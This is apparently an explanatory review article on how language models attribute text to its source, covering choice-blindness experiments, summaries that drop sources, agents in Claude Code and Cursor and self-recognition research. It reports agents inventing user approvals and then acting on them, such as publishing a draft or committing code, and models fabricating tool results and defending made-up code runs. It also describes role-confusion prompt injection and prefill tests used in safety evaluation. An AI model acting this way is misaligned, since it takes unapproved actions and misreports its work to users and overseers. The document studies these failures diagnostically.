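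Wu also found that models were more likely to accept a false account when their original preference was weak. But he inferred the strength of a preference from the dataset's human label, counting a choice as strong if it agreed with the label and weak if it did not. The result may only mean that models are easier to mislead when they disagree with human annotators.

### Removing the earlier reasoning

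Wu then ran a version in which the model's first reply contained only the letter of its choice, without its reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, removing the reasoning made blindness "surge from near-zero to over 50%". That is true of DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance of the false account rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models. One model showed the opposite pattern, and six caught the false account almost every time with or without their earlier reasoning.

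DeepSeek-R1 could write "A", read in the next message that it had preferred B, and then explain why B was better. Even in this version, the letter it had written stayed in the conversation, so the result does not show what happens when a model loses the record of its choice.

Wu attributes the difference between models to how they check the user's claim. Some models compare the claim with the wording of their earlier reasons, so they have little to compare it with when those reasons are removed. Others reread the two responses and work out again which is better. This explanation is plausible, but Wu did not test it directly. A model might also treat a single letter as a slip that the user is correcting, while a paragraph of reasons is hard to dismiss as a typing error. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, but Wu's software removed this hidden reasoning from the transcript. When Wu also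 removed the visible reasons, only a single letter remained of the model's earlier output.

One way to test whether a model has adopted the false choice as its own could be to check whether it defends that choice later. Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that a model is more reluctant to change its answer when it can see its own earlier answer. The effect vanished when they attributed the visible answer to another model. A model that believes the false choice was its own should therefore be more reluctant to give it up than one that has merely gone along with the user.

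### Giving way to the user

In Wu's third condition, the experimenter correctly named the model's choice, said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median switching rate among 13 models was 91.4%. Wu excluded the other two models because a coding error had added a false account to the pressure.

Models that nearly always corrected a false statement about their choice abandoned that same choice when a user disagreed with it. They could do this while still being able to identify exactly what they had chosen. The 91.4% figure measures deference, but an auditor who saw only the final answers could easily mistake that deference for forgetting.

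*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes experiments that implanted false beliefs about the user's request in a small reasoning model (seven billion parameters), which then treated them as genuine. In one example, the model insisted that the user had asked for a haiku followed by a sonnet, even when the user asked, "Are you sure that's what I asked?" It defended other implanted requests in the same way, such as one to reply in French. These are single examples from one model, but they show that a model can be wrong about who said what even when it isn't trying to please the user.

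### Why the human result is not comparable

The rate was similar in Wu's experiment on people, who had to justify choices that had been swapped on screen. They missed 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. This doesn't show that models know their own choices better than people do, because the participants had no transcript and saw the full text of the false choice. The models had both responses and their own earlier answer in front of them, and the experimenter only named the wrong letter.

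The participants' explanations also suggest that people who miss a swap have not necessarily forgotten their choice. Wu had language models sort the explanations by the response they drew on, then checked the results by hand. Only 21% clearly drew on the false choice. One such participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response for a claim about the brightest object in the sky. Another 34.5% drew on the response the participant actually chose, and 35.5% were too vague to tell. In the remaining 9%, the participant reported the swap.

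### Keeping the content but losing its source

Neither Ranjan and colleagues nor Wu tried to remove the source of a memory while leaving its content intact, so a model that fails their tests may have failed to find the right passage or gone along with a user. Xu (2026) gives a more direct demonstration in *Mine or Yours?*, which linked two copies of the same small model. Each copy read a private card about choosing a delivery service. One card told its reader to prioritise speed, for example, and the other reliability. Only the first card mentioned a surcharge. Xu then let the second copy read the activations the first had stored while reading its card, as if they were part of the second copy's own context.

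The second copy gave the correct surcharge in every answer, so it had received the information. But when Xu asked which priority it had received at the start, it named the other copy's priority in about 49% of answers, for both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. It never did so without the link. A model that knew both priorities but did not distinguish its own from the other copy's would also be wrong about half the time. The card was labeled with its owner's name, but this made little difference, even when Xu rewrote the card in the third person.

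The same information caused much less confusion as text. When the first copy described its decision in a message signed with its name, neither Qwen nor Llama claimed the first copy's priority as its own. Without the signature, Qwen did so in 14.6% of answers and Llama never did. The position of the stored activations also mattered. They overlapped with the receiver's own context in the original link, and when Xu moved them in front of that context, Qwen's error rate fell to 5.0% but Llama's only to 43.4%. Few current products connect models in this way, so the experiment is better evidence of how a model can lose track of a source than of how often this happens.

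*VoxMem* (2026), a test of 15 models that process speech, found that they remembered what someone had said far better than who had said it. In most of their errors about speakers, the models attributed remembered information to the wrong person. Text transcripts normally prevent this problem by labelling each message with its speaker.

Those labels often disappear when a harness replaces a long conversation with a summary. Models can cope well when a summary drops content. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), the experimenters gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, compressed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length and asked about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% correctly, said the rest were gone and got none wrong. Twenty questions are too few to give a precise rate, but the result shows that a model can notice a gap in what it knows.

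A summary can keep a claim but drop its source, leaving no sign that anything is missing. For example, a user might say that a deadline might be Friday, and the summary might state that it is Friday. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) argues that a wrong conclusion without its source is worse than an empty memory, because the model repeats it confidently instead of saying that it does not know.

Summaries can also mix up sources by adding material. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) studied the summaries that agents rely on during long tasks. The instructions for these summaries usually ask for decisions and next steps, so the summarising model adds its own reasoning to the facts from the tools, and the agent cannot tell the two apart afterwards. Min and Chen traced 83% of failed runs to an action that carried out an entry in the summary, and most of those entries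 had no support in any tool output. This doesn't prove that the entries caused the failures, since agents may also act on unsupported entries in runs that succeed.

### Small models and artificial tasks

The models in both main experiments were small or are now old. Ranjan and colleagues tested nothing newer than Llama 4, and Wu tested no model that would count among the strongest in October 2026. Neither experiment appears to have a published replication on such a model. Newer models may well be better at finding a word in a short list, so the near-chance results from Gemma 3 are a poor guide to how they would perform.

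The tasks were also unlike most real conversations. With lists of word pairs, the experimenters know the source of every word, but the lists contain none of the clues a discussion provides, such as who was arguing for what. They also leave out shared authorship, which is common when a person and a model edit a document together. Evidence from ordinary use is mostly anecdotal. For instance, Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, describes asking a model whether "we" were sneaking the wrong material into a jointly written section. The model replied that "you've been sneaking" it in.

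## Agents that take their own text for a user's instruction or a tool's result

An agent that misjudges who said what can publish a file or shut down a server because of text no user wrote, whereas Wu's models only gave a wrong answer when they misremembered their choices. Most of the evidence on such errors comes from users' reports from 2026, mainly about Claude Code, and few of the reports include the records needed to find the cause.

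### Approvals that nobody gave

Dwyer had asked Claude Code only to start a local preview of his draft and list the five worst errors. The agent wrote "Please deploy" itself, treated it as his instruction, and published the draft, which it could do because he had switched off its permission prompts. After telling Dwyer that the message was his, it offered to fix the errors anyway, then corrected and republished the article.

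The agent made two errors here, first writing a reply in the user's voice and later attributing that reply to the user. Only the first error is visible in Dwyer's other example, in which the agent was looking for cheap flights. It asked whether to search again for the missing routes, then answered in the user's voice. It wrote that what it had was enough, that the $875 fares between Amsterdam and Johannesburg looked best, and, for the rest, "I'll check Skyscanner manually".

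In April, Dwyer added two cases from other people. A Reddit user reported that Claude had written "Tear down the H100 too" and then claimed the instruction came from the user. It was an order to shut down a machine with an expensive Nvidia chip. A programmer called nathell shared a full transcript in which Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and approved its own request. According to nathell, several background commands had finished after the question, and Claude Code mistook their notices for user input.

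Contributors to the forum LessWrong describe similar behaviour in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*. They saw it with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 while the agent was monitoring training runs in a loop. Between checks, the agent would write itself a message labelled as coming from a human. Some of these messages asked it to change how it monitored the runs, and it then made the change. In one contributor's session, Claude asked whether to commit its work, a notice arrived that a subagent had finished an experiment, and the next line read "Yes, please commit". The user interrupted to say they hadn't typed that, and Claude agreed and disregarded the message. Claude may have recognised its error, or it may have deferred to the user, as Wu's models did when someone disagreed with them.

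These reports are not equally strong evidence. Dwyer saw his two cases himself and published screenshots, but he got the Reddit case from someone else's screenshot. Outsiders can check the order of events in nathell's case against the transcript. In both nathell's case and the LessWrong session, the agent asks a question, the software delivers a notice, and an answer then appears in the user's voice. A plausible explanation is that a user's reply is the most likely text to follow the agent's question, so if the harness gives the model another turn before the user has replied, the model may write that reply itself.

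One LessWrong commenter raised a more worrying possibility, that a model could avoid choosing between obeying its instructions and cheating by inventing a user who lets it skip a test. In both of Dwyer's examples, the invented message let the agent finish sooner. But the invented message in the LessWrong user's example gave the agent extra work, and nobody has tested whether models invent convenient messages more often than inconvenient ones.

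### Three causes and the records that separate them

At least three faults could produce these incidents. The harness may label the model's own text, or text the harness inserted, as the user's. The model may generate a user turn inside its own, sometimes including the speaker label. Or the labels may all be correct but the model may misread them, for example by taking a notice that a command has finished as permission to continue.

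To tell these apart, an investigator needs a log of what the user typed, the exact output of each call to the model, and the exact input to the next call.

| Cause | What the model's output contains | What its next input contains |
|---|---|---|
| The harness mislabelled the words | The words as ordinary assistant text or reasoning, or no trace of them | The words in a user message |
| The model generated a user's turn | The words as a reply from the user, sometimes with an imitation label | The words in the assistant's message |
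| The model misread correct labels | No invented reply, but an action or claim that assumes the user approved | The right label on every message |

The log should preserve token IDs as well as readable text, because a real role marker and ordinary text that spells out the same characters can look identical on a screen, although the model receives them as different tokens. Chat software normally stops generating when the model produces the marker that ends its turn. An imitation marker in ordinary text would not trigger this safeguard, but a real marker for a user's turn in the middle of a reply would mean that the safeguard had failed.

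The causes can also combine. In Dwyer's first example, the model may have generated a user's reply and later misread the correct label on it.

When Dwyer blamed the harness, he suspected that Claude Code was labelling the model's internal reasoning as the user's, which would explain why the model was so sure that he had sent the message. A reader who was writing software to process Claude Code's transcripts offered some support, reporting that they store messages from subagents under the type "user", with other fields to distinguish them. But "Please deploy" doesn't sound like internal reasoning, and a labelling fault doesn't generate text, so some model must have written the remark about $875 fares, though not necessarily as part of the agent's reply. If a harness used a model to suggest the user's next message and then submitted the suggestion by mistake, the screen could look the same.

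Similar reports from other products, including ChatGPT's website, make a bug specific to Claude Code a less likely cause. Those products also have harnesses, though, so a harness fault is still possible. Dwyer also noted that the problem tends to appear as conversations approach the context limit, but a nearly full context could cause errors in the software as well as the model. A saved session file would be better evidence than his screenshots, but it may not show exactly what the model received, because the harness writes the file and the provider converts each request into tokens on its own servers, where users can't see the result.

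The best-diagnosed incident had two of the causes at once. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a support thread from May 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor describes a session with Claude Opus 4.7. The agent had offered options A, B and C. Before the user answered, a message appeared that said "I choose B" in Chinese, with a date, a time and the tags that Cursor puts around a user's query. The agent responded as if the user had sent it. Other messages said that the agent's previous response had been interrupted and that it should continue.

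Cursor's staff confirmed two known bugs. The harness was adding the message about an interruption even after complete replies. The model was also copying speaker labels and tags from its prompt into its output, where they looked like a user's message. Staff blamed this partly on the harness too, because it had not escaped the tags (marked them as plain text). Together the bugs created a loop that consumed the user's allowance. Staff later said that newer versions had made the false interruptions much less common, but that they were still tracking the imitation user messages. Their explanation is stronger evidence than a user's guess, although they published no raw requests that outsiders could check.

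### Whether models go by labels or by style

A model could mistake who wrote a text even when its role label is correct, because the model judges the author partly by the text's style. Earlier studies moved instructions from one role to another and found that models often produced the same output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* points out that a model could do this because it failed to notice the role or because it noticed and ignored it. To distinguish these cases, the paper used probes, simple classifiers trained to read one property from a model's activations.

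The experimenters trained the probes on passages of ordinary web text, showing each passage once under the markers of each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were the same each time, a probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The experimenters then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the average probability of being reasoning was 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. Without any markers, the probability for the model's reasoning was 83%. With the whole conversation inside user markers, it was 85%, and the probability that the reasoning was user text was only 2%.

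Other roles showed the same pattern. In three of the models tested, text in a user's style scored 88% to nearly 100% as the user's when it was under user markers, and 79% to 88% when it was under tool markers. The paper also found that text can gain the authority of a more trusted role by imitating that role's style, which is a security problem.

The results are strong evidence that style and markers affect the same internal signal, but weaker evidence about authorship. When a user pastes in someone's reasoning, a probe can correctly identify it as reasoning without showing that the model attributes the text to itself. Li and colleagues used neutral texts and found that the label alone changed some models' answers about authorship. Labels may therefore matter most when the wording gives little indication of who wrote the text.

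If Claude behaves like these models, style could explain why it credited "Please deploy" to Dwyer, since the phrase sounds like a user's request even under an assistant label, but not why Claude wrote it. Someone with the raw record could test this explanation by changing the sentence to "I will leave the typos and deploy", replaying the conversation with every label the same, and asking Claude who decided to publish.

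### Results from tools that never ran

Models also make things up and credit them to tools. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, documented an early form of this in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). In their tests, OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT, and defended such claims when users questioned them. It had no tool for running code, so a mislabelled tool result can't explain these claims. The researchers suggested that one contributing factor was that o3 couldn't see its reasoning from earlier turns, so it had to reconstruct an explanation when asked how it had reached an answer.

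The agents of 2026 have tools, so the results they invent are harder to spot among real ones. Claude Code can send several tool calls at once, such as five edits to different files. If one fails, Claude Code may cancel the others, whose results then come back empty or as a cancellation notice. According to *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (Yurukusa, 2026), the model sometimes writes the output it expected instead, such as a message that a command succeeded. That text stays in the conversation, where later steps can build on it as if a tool had returned it.

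Yurukusa traces the pattern to several threads on Claude Code's public issue tracker. According to issue 63538, Opus 4.8 invented both tool output and a user instruction after a partly cancelled batch, so the two kinds of false attribution can occur together. According to issue 63884, the model described results before parallel tasks had finished. Issues 64247 and 64047 concern the cancellations. The threads are bug reports from users, not findings by Anthropic, and Yurukusa is an outside developer who sells a handbook on such failures.

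A second article by Yurukusa, *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (2026), describes a case in which the model quoted a flight price of $891 a person before its search had returned. The search then found a price of about $645, so the invented figure was about 38% too high. The harness could not have mislabelled a result, because none existed when the model gave its figure. Other users reported that the model wrote that it had this habit and would stop, then did it again in the next turn.

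In June, one user checked the raw session log after the model claimed to have used a tool, and found no record of a call. The log is the right place to check because it keeps calls and results separate from the model's prose. If there is no call, the model probably invented the action. If a call is followed by a cancellation notice but the model reported success, it misread or ignored the notice. If the log shows an empty result but the command did produce output, the harness lost the output.

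Even a call's absence from the session log doesn't quite prove that the model never attempted it. Issue 62123, another long-running thread that Yurukusa lists, concerns tool calls that Claude Code could not parse. If the harness discards a malformed call without recording it, the log won't show the attempt. The model's raw output would show it, and checking the file or server directly would show whether anything had changed.

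### Counting the failures and changing the harness

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports. Dwyer noticed the problem several times in one day and then not again for months, and he suspects that people notice it only when an agent gives itself permission to do something bad. By early June, the two main threads on invented results had 15 and 11 reactions, but these count interested readers rather than failures. Nobody has published the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

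Comparisons between models are also unreliable. Some users said that the invented tool results stopped or became rarer when they returned to Opus 4.7. Yurukusa recommends switching back but acknowledges having no controlled test, and Opus 4.7 was the model in the Cursor incident and in one of the LessWrong examples. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026) counts 58 releases of the harness between 21 May and 19 July, so a user who switched models during that period may also have switched harness versions.

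A fault in the harness can look like a fault in the model. Anthropic describes a bug in how Claude Code managed context that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from later requests. Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Several human and automated code reviews missed the bug. An unrelated change to how the software displayed reasoning then hid the bug in most command-line sessions, which made it hard for Anthropic to reproduce.

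Anthropic has since made Claude Code distinguish more strictly between sources of messages. According to *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months*, a message relayed from another session no longer carries the user's authority. Scheduled tasks and automatic triggers from other services can start work but can't approve a pending action, and an agent that delegates a task to another can't approve actions on the user's behalf. Notices from background tasks now include a statement that no human was involved, which addresses the sequence nathell described.

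That statement helps only if the model reads it correctly. The approval rules are more robust because the software enforces them by checking where a message came from, whatever the model believes. However, they would probably not have stopped the publication of Dwyer's draft, since he had turned off approval prompts.

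## Recognising one's own writing without a record of having written it

When a user pastes an essay into a new chat and asks whether the model wrote it, the model can use only the essay's wording and whatever it learned in training about how it and others write. Researchers who tested whether models can recognise their own writing this way reached opposite conclusions, partly because they asked the question in two different ways.

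### Choosing from a pair and judging a single text

In a paired test, the model reads one text it wrote and one by a person or another model, and picks its own. In a single-text test, it reads one text and says whether it wrote it.

A model with a strong bias towards answering "no" can pick out its own text from a pair but fail to recognise it when asked about one text at a time. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 10% after reading its own text and 4% after reading someone else's. Asked about each text separately, it answers "no" both times, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Asked to choose between the two, it picks its own, because the bias lowers the probability of "yes" for both texts and so cancels out in the comparison.

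Pairs are also easier for an unbiased judge, because they offer more evidence. In the standard signal detection model, a judge with a d' of 2 is right about 84% of the time on single texts and 92% on pairs. But in a forced choice, a model that can't tell which text is its own still has to pick one, and it may go by any visible difference, such as quality.

Studies in 2024 disagreed about this weakness. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models could recognise their own summaries of news articles better than chance, and that models that were better at this favoured their own text more strongly. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that GPT-4 could tell its summaries from human ones in both formats. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson and colleagues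 had models answer questions and later try to identify their own answers, but found no consistent recognition. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models chose the answer they considered best, whoever had written it.

St. Amand and colleagues reconciled much of this by running both formats on 21 models, with texts from four kinds of task: summaries, general chat, safety questions and code. A model's success depended heavily on its opponent's quality, as measured by ratings from Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers. Models did very well against lower-rated models and often worse than chance against higher-rated ones, because they claimed the better text as their own. The researchers also asked models which text in a pair was better, and the results correlated closely with those from asking which text was their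 own.

Quality explained only part of the result. The researchers also estimated how accurate each model would be against an opponent with the same rating. Some of their estimates appear below. The single-text scores give equal weight to the model's own texts and other texts.

| | Choosing from a pair | Judging a single text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B, without reasoning | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
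| Claude Opus 4.1, without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| Average of all models with a rating | 59.9% | 54.0% |

The test format can therefore reverse the conclusion about a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to recognise its own writing when tested only on pairs, but not when tested only on single texts.

Even the 59.9% may partly reflect judgements of quality. Two models with the same rating please voters equally often, but each presumably writes the kind of answer it rates highly. A model could then pick its own text because it seemed better, without recognising it. The researchers also did not control for length.

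### Ten models that rarely knew their own text

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, October 2025) reports the most pessimistic results. The study tested GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3, GLM-4.5, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all the texts twice, once by answering yes or no to whether it had written the text and once by picking the author from a list of the ten models.

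The models named the right author between 10% and 11% of the time for both short and long texts; random guessing would be right 10% of the time. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of answers for short texts and 97.7% for long ones, although GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the texts. Only five models named themselves as the author of any short text, and only four did so for any long text.

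In the yes-or-no task, only one text in ten was the model's own, so always answering "no" would score 90%. No model beat that score, and average accuracy was 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered "yes". GLM answered "yes" for nearly half of all the texts, and Gemini did so for few of the short texts but most of the long ones.

Accuracy fell with longer texts, which surprised Bai and colleagues because longer texts should contain more clues. But the fall doesn't show that recognition got worse. Because so few of the texts are its own, a model that answers "yes" at random becomes less accurate the more often it does so. Answering "yes" to a random 10% of the texts gives an accuracy of 82%, and answering "yes" to 22% gives about 72%. Gemini's change of behaviour probably accounts for much of the fall.

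Every model had an F1 score below 30%. This score combines the share of a model's claims that were right with the share of its own texts that it claimed. A model that claimed every text as its own would score 18%, so these results are consistent with only a little recognition.

### Inability or reluctance

Some of the "no" answers look like caution. GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea", which is sensible when most of the texts are by others. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models not to claim authorship.

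Caution cannot explain all the results. A model that merely avoids naming itself should still be able to name other authors, and these models could not. GLM and Gemini were also not cautious, since they attributed many texts to themselves, usually wrongly.

Some models also didn't reliably recognise their own names. When asked who it was, GLM said it was Claude half the time. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" on the list of candidates as a fake, saying OpenAI had not released such a model. A model that doesn't recognise its own name can't pick itself from a list, even if it knows its own style well.

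The answers alone don't show whether the four models that almost never said "yes" were unable to recognise their own texts or only reluctant to say "yes". The probabilities behind the answers could help separate the two. If a model gave "yes" a slightly higher probability for its own texts than for others, it would have some ability to recognise them that wasn't visible in its answers.

More recent models can do part of what earlier ones could not. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, November 2026) asked five models which AI had written a story, news article or opinion piece, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for nearly all of them. For texts from the other eight developers' models,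 even Fable 5.2 was right only 35% of the time.

A model that can identify a text's developer can still fail to recognise its own writing. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Models apparently learn these styles from published text, and most of a model's training takes place before any of its own writing has been published. A new Claude model may therefore recognise that a Claude model wrote a text without being able to tell which one. Desai and colleagues asked "which model wrote this?" and not "did you write this?", so their results don't show whether the same models would admit to having written a text.

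### Length, content and borrowed styles

A model can sometimes identify its own writing by a feature such as length, without recognising its style. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) gave the Llama model pairs of summaries or continuations of a text. It could initially distinguish its own writing from people's and, in most of the datasets, from other AI models'. But its texts were usually longer, and it was using length as a clue. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its writing from people's but mostly lost the ability to distinguish it from other AI models'.

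Length can be a legitimate cue for self-recognition, however. The chat version of Llama correctly treated greater length as a sign of its own writing, and Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that it had learned a fact about how it writes. The base version, which has not had chat training, also responded to the difference in length but attributed the longer texts to someone else.

Researchers usually have every model respond to the same prompts so that topic doesn't reveal the author, but the responses can still differ in content. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B refused most of the safety questions that St. Amand and colleagues used, and it did unusually well at judging whether a single text from that set was its own, which it could do by looking for refusals.

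Models that share training data are harder to tell apart. The strongest models that Desai and colleagues tested attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Yet Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% of the texts by an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, to Moonshot. Anthropic has accused both companies of training their models on Claude's outputs, and the misattributions are consistent with this. The judging models could also have defaulted to a familiar name for an unfamiliar model. But they noted the same dry wit in the new Kimi and GLM texts as in Claude's, and found it far less often in texts by those companies' earlier models. If Anthropic is right, a Claude model that mistook a Kimi text for its own would still have correctly identified the source of the style.

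### What a model's activations contain

Ackerman and Panickssery also showed Llama 3 8B one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. They counted the model as correct if "yes" had a higher probability after its own text than after a human one, even if both probabilities were low, so a general reluctance to answer "yes" did not lower its score. The chat version scored between 57% and 66% on three of the four datasets and was not clearly better than chance on the fourth. The base version scored about 50% on all four.

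The paper concludes that the chat model learned its own style from exposure to its own outputs during chat training. That is plausible, but the base model is also worse at following instructions, so it may have failed because it did not understand the task.

Researchers looked for the part of the model's activations that corresponds to a claim of authorship. They took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly, recorded the activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average for human texts from the average for its own. This gave them a direction, which is a pattern of numbers that can be added to the activations or subtracted from them. Adding enough of it in the middle layers made the model claim every text, and subtracting it made the model deny every text, regardless of who wrote it. For example, the model answered "I think that I wrote this!" when the direction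 was added, about a news article on election lawsuits that it had previously credited, correctly, to a journalist.

Removing the direction altogether reduced the share of texts the model claimed to have written from about 50% to below 30%. Adding the direction only to the text being judged, and not to the answer, also changed the verdict. Adding it did not make the model more likely to say "yes" to an unrelated question, so the direction seems fairly specific to authorship.

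The direction made the model claim more or fewer texts as its own, but it did not make those claims more accurate. This supports the idea that a model's tendency to claim texts can vary separately from its ability to tell them apart. The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were unpleasant or highly technical, so it may represent how much a text sounds like a chatbot.

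Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Surgery* that models can distinguish their own texts internally but lose this information when they reduce it to a "yes" or "no". They tried to use this information to correct the answers of three models with about eight billion parameters each, whose average accuracy on single texts was between 39% and 49%. They recorded the models' activations for texts of known authorship and used these to define a region for each source. They then assigned each new text to the region it matched better, and edited the model's activations so that its answer agreed with that assignment. Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek.

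These figures measure how well the researchers' classifier works, because the classifier decides who wrote the text and the edit makes the model repeat that decision. A classifier trained on labelled examples can find differences that the model itself never uses. The results also depended on who wrote the other texts, with Qwen's accuracy rising to 99.5% against human texts but only to 65.7% against Llama's.

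*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, June 2026) showed that a model's activations can strongly indicate whether it or a person wrote a text. Four small models summarised BBC articles in one or two sentences. A simple classifier then used each model's average activations as it processed a summary to distinguish its own summaries from human ones. For every model, the classifier had at least a 98.6% chance of ranking a random summary by the model above a random human one, even when the model saw only the summary and not the article or the instructions.

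Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, worked almost as well as the classifier when the model could see the article and instructions. Without them, it was near chance for the three Llama models. For Ministral it scored 32%, which means the human summaries were usually easier to predict than the model's own. Predictability is therefore a good clue to authorship only if the model can also see the prompt, which a user who pastes in an old essay often leaves out.

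The test included no summaries by other AI models, so the classifier may have learned to detect AI writing in general. To tell apart copies of the same model, Ardoin and colleagues also added a different random pattern to each copy's activations while it wrote. They then passed the finished text through the model again and trained a second classifier to identify the pattern. With two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, this classifier scored 99.1 out of 100. The method could help an auditor identify which copy wrote a text, but only if the developer had added the patterns in advance.

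### Claiming whatever sounds like the Assistant

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026), the other study from June 2026, suggests what a model compares a text with when judging whether it wrote it. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was asked whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries, about 30 in each condition. It put the probability at 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for those by people. But it was about as confident that it had written summaries by its base version. It mostly disowned its own summaries when their words had been picked so randomly that they came out strange.

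Asvin G. then told the same model to write as 22 characters. Back in its normal role as the Assistant, the model claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05, although the same weights had produced both. The characters also judged authorship. The pirate claimed the dragon's text with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

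The Assistant was less likely to claim to have written a character's text if, while reading it, the Assistant was much more uncertain about the next word than the model was when playing that character (correlation −0.81). The model also denied writing famous passages that it had memorised and could predict easily, so ease of prediction alone was not enough for it to claim a text.

Characters very unlike the Assistant tended to claim a text if it was easier for them to predict than for the Assistant, and this comparison worked better for them than the earlier one. Asvin G. suggests that a model in character in effect compares how likely it is to have written the text with how likely the ordinary Assistant is to have written it. To check whether the Assistant was special, Asvin G. put other characters in its place in the calculation. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant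 was among the three best points of comparison. For characters that resembled the Assistant, it was a poor one.

These are correlations from a single model released in 2024, and Asvin G. presents the explanation as a hypothesis. Ackerman and Panickssery found almost no relation between predictability and the answers of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. It would have done better in most cases if it had relied on predictability. Size may explain the difference, since Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models were less uncertain on their own text, and that this drop was greater in larger models.

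### Judging a style

Models can recognise human authors in much the same way. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had been public. They also had the model rate how familiar it was with each reviewer's name. It named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people in the most familiar group and for none by people it did not know. Asvin G. found signs that Llama uses some of the same internal features to recognise its own writing and that of famous authors.

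A model can also learn to identify another model's style as its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify texts by a Qwen model as its own, and it continued to do so in kinds of test not included in the training. This would be hard to explain if the model were using a private record of what it had written.

In these experiments, models therefore recognise their writing by its style. When a model correctly identifies yesterday's essay as its own, it does so because the essay reads like its work, as a critic might attribute an unsigned painting. An essay by another copy of the model, or by a different model trained on its outputs, would also read like its work. If the user had asked for the essay in the voice of a pirate, the model might well deny having written it.

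## Detecting words that were put into the model's turn

When a model judges in a new chat whether it wrote an essay, it has only the wording as evidence. Within a single conversation, it also has the messages that led up to each reply and the activations it stored while processing them. The prefill test measures whether a model can use this extra evidence. An experimenter writes words in the model's turn, then asks the model whether it meant them. The inserted words are labeled as the assistant's, so a model that detects the insertion must be relying on something other than the label.

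Whether a model can detect inserted text matters to people who test models for safety. They often insert text into a model's turn to put the model in a situation it would rarely reach by itself, such as partway through a fraud, and then see whether it continues. If the model can detect that someone else wrote the earlier part, its response may be a poor guide to what it would do after starting the fraud itself.

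### A word the model did not choose

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a one-word version of the test on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He gave the model a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked which word came to mind. He then filled in the model's reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". His next message asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident.

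A model doesn't need introspection to give that answer, because any reader can see that bread has little to do with a crooked painting. Lindsey therefore changed the model's internal state and left the text alone. He recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words, leaving a pattern of numbers that represents bread. He then added this pattern to the activations at the tokens of the sentence about the painting, so that the concept of bread was already active in the model when the word appeared in its reply. He calls this method concept injection.

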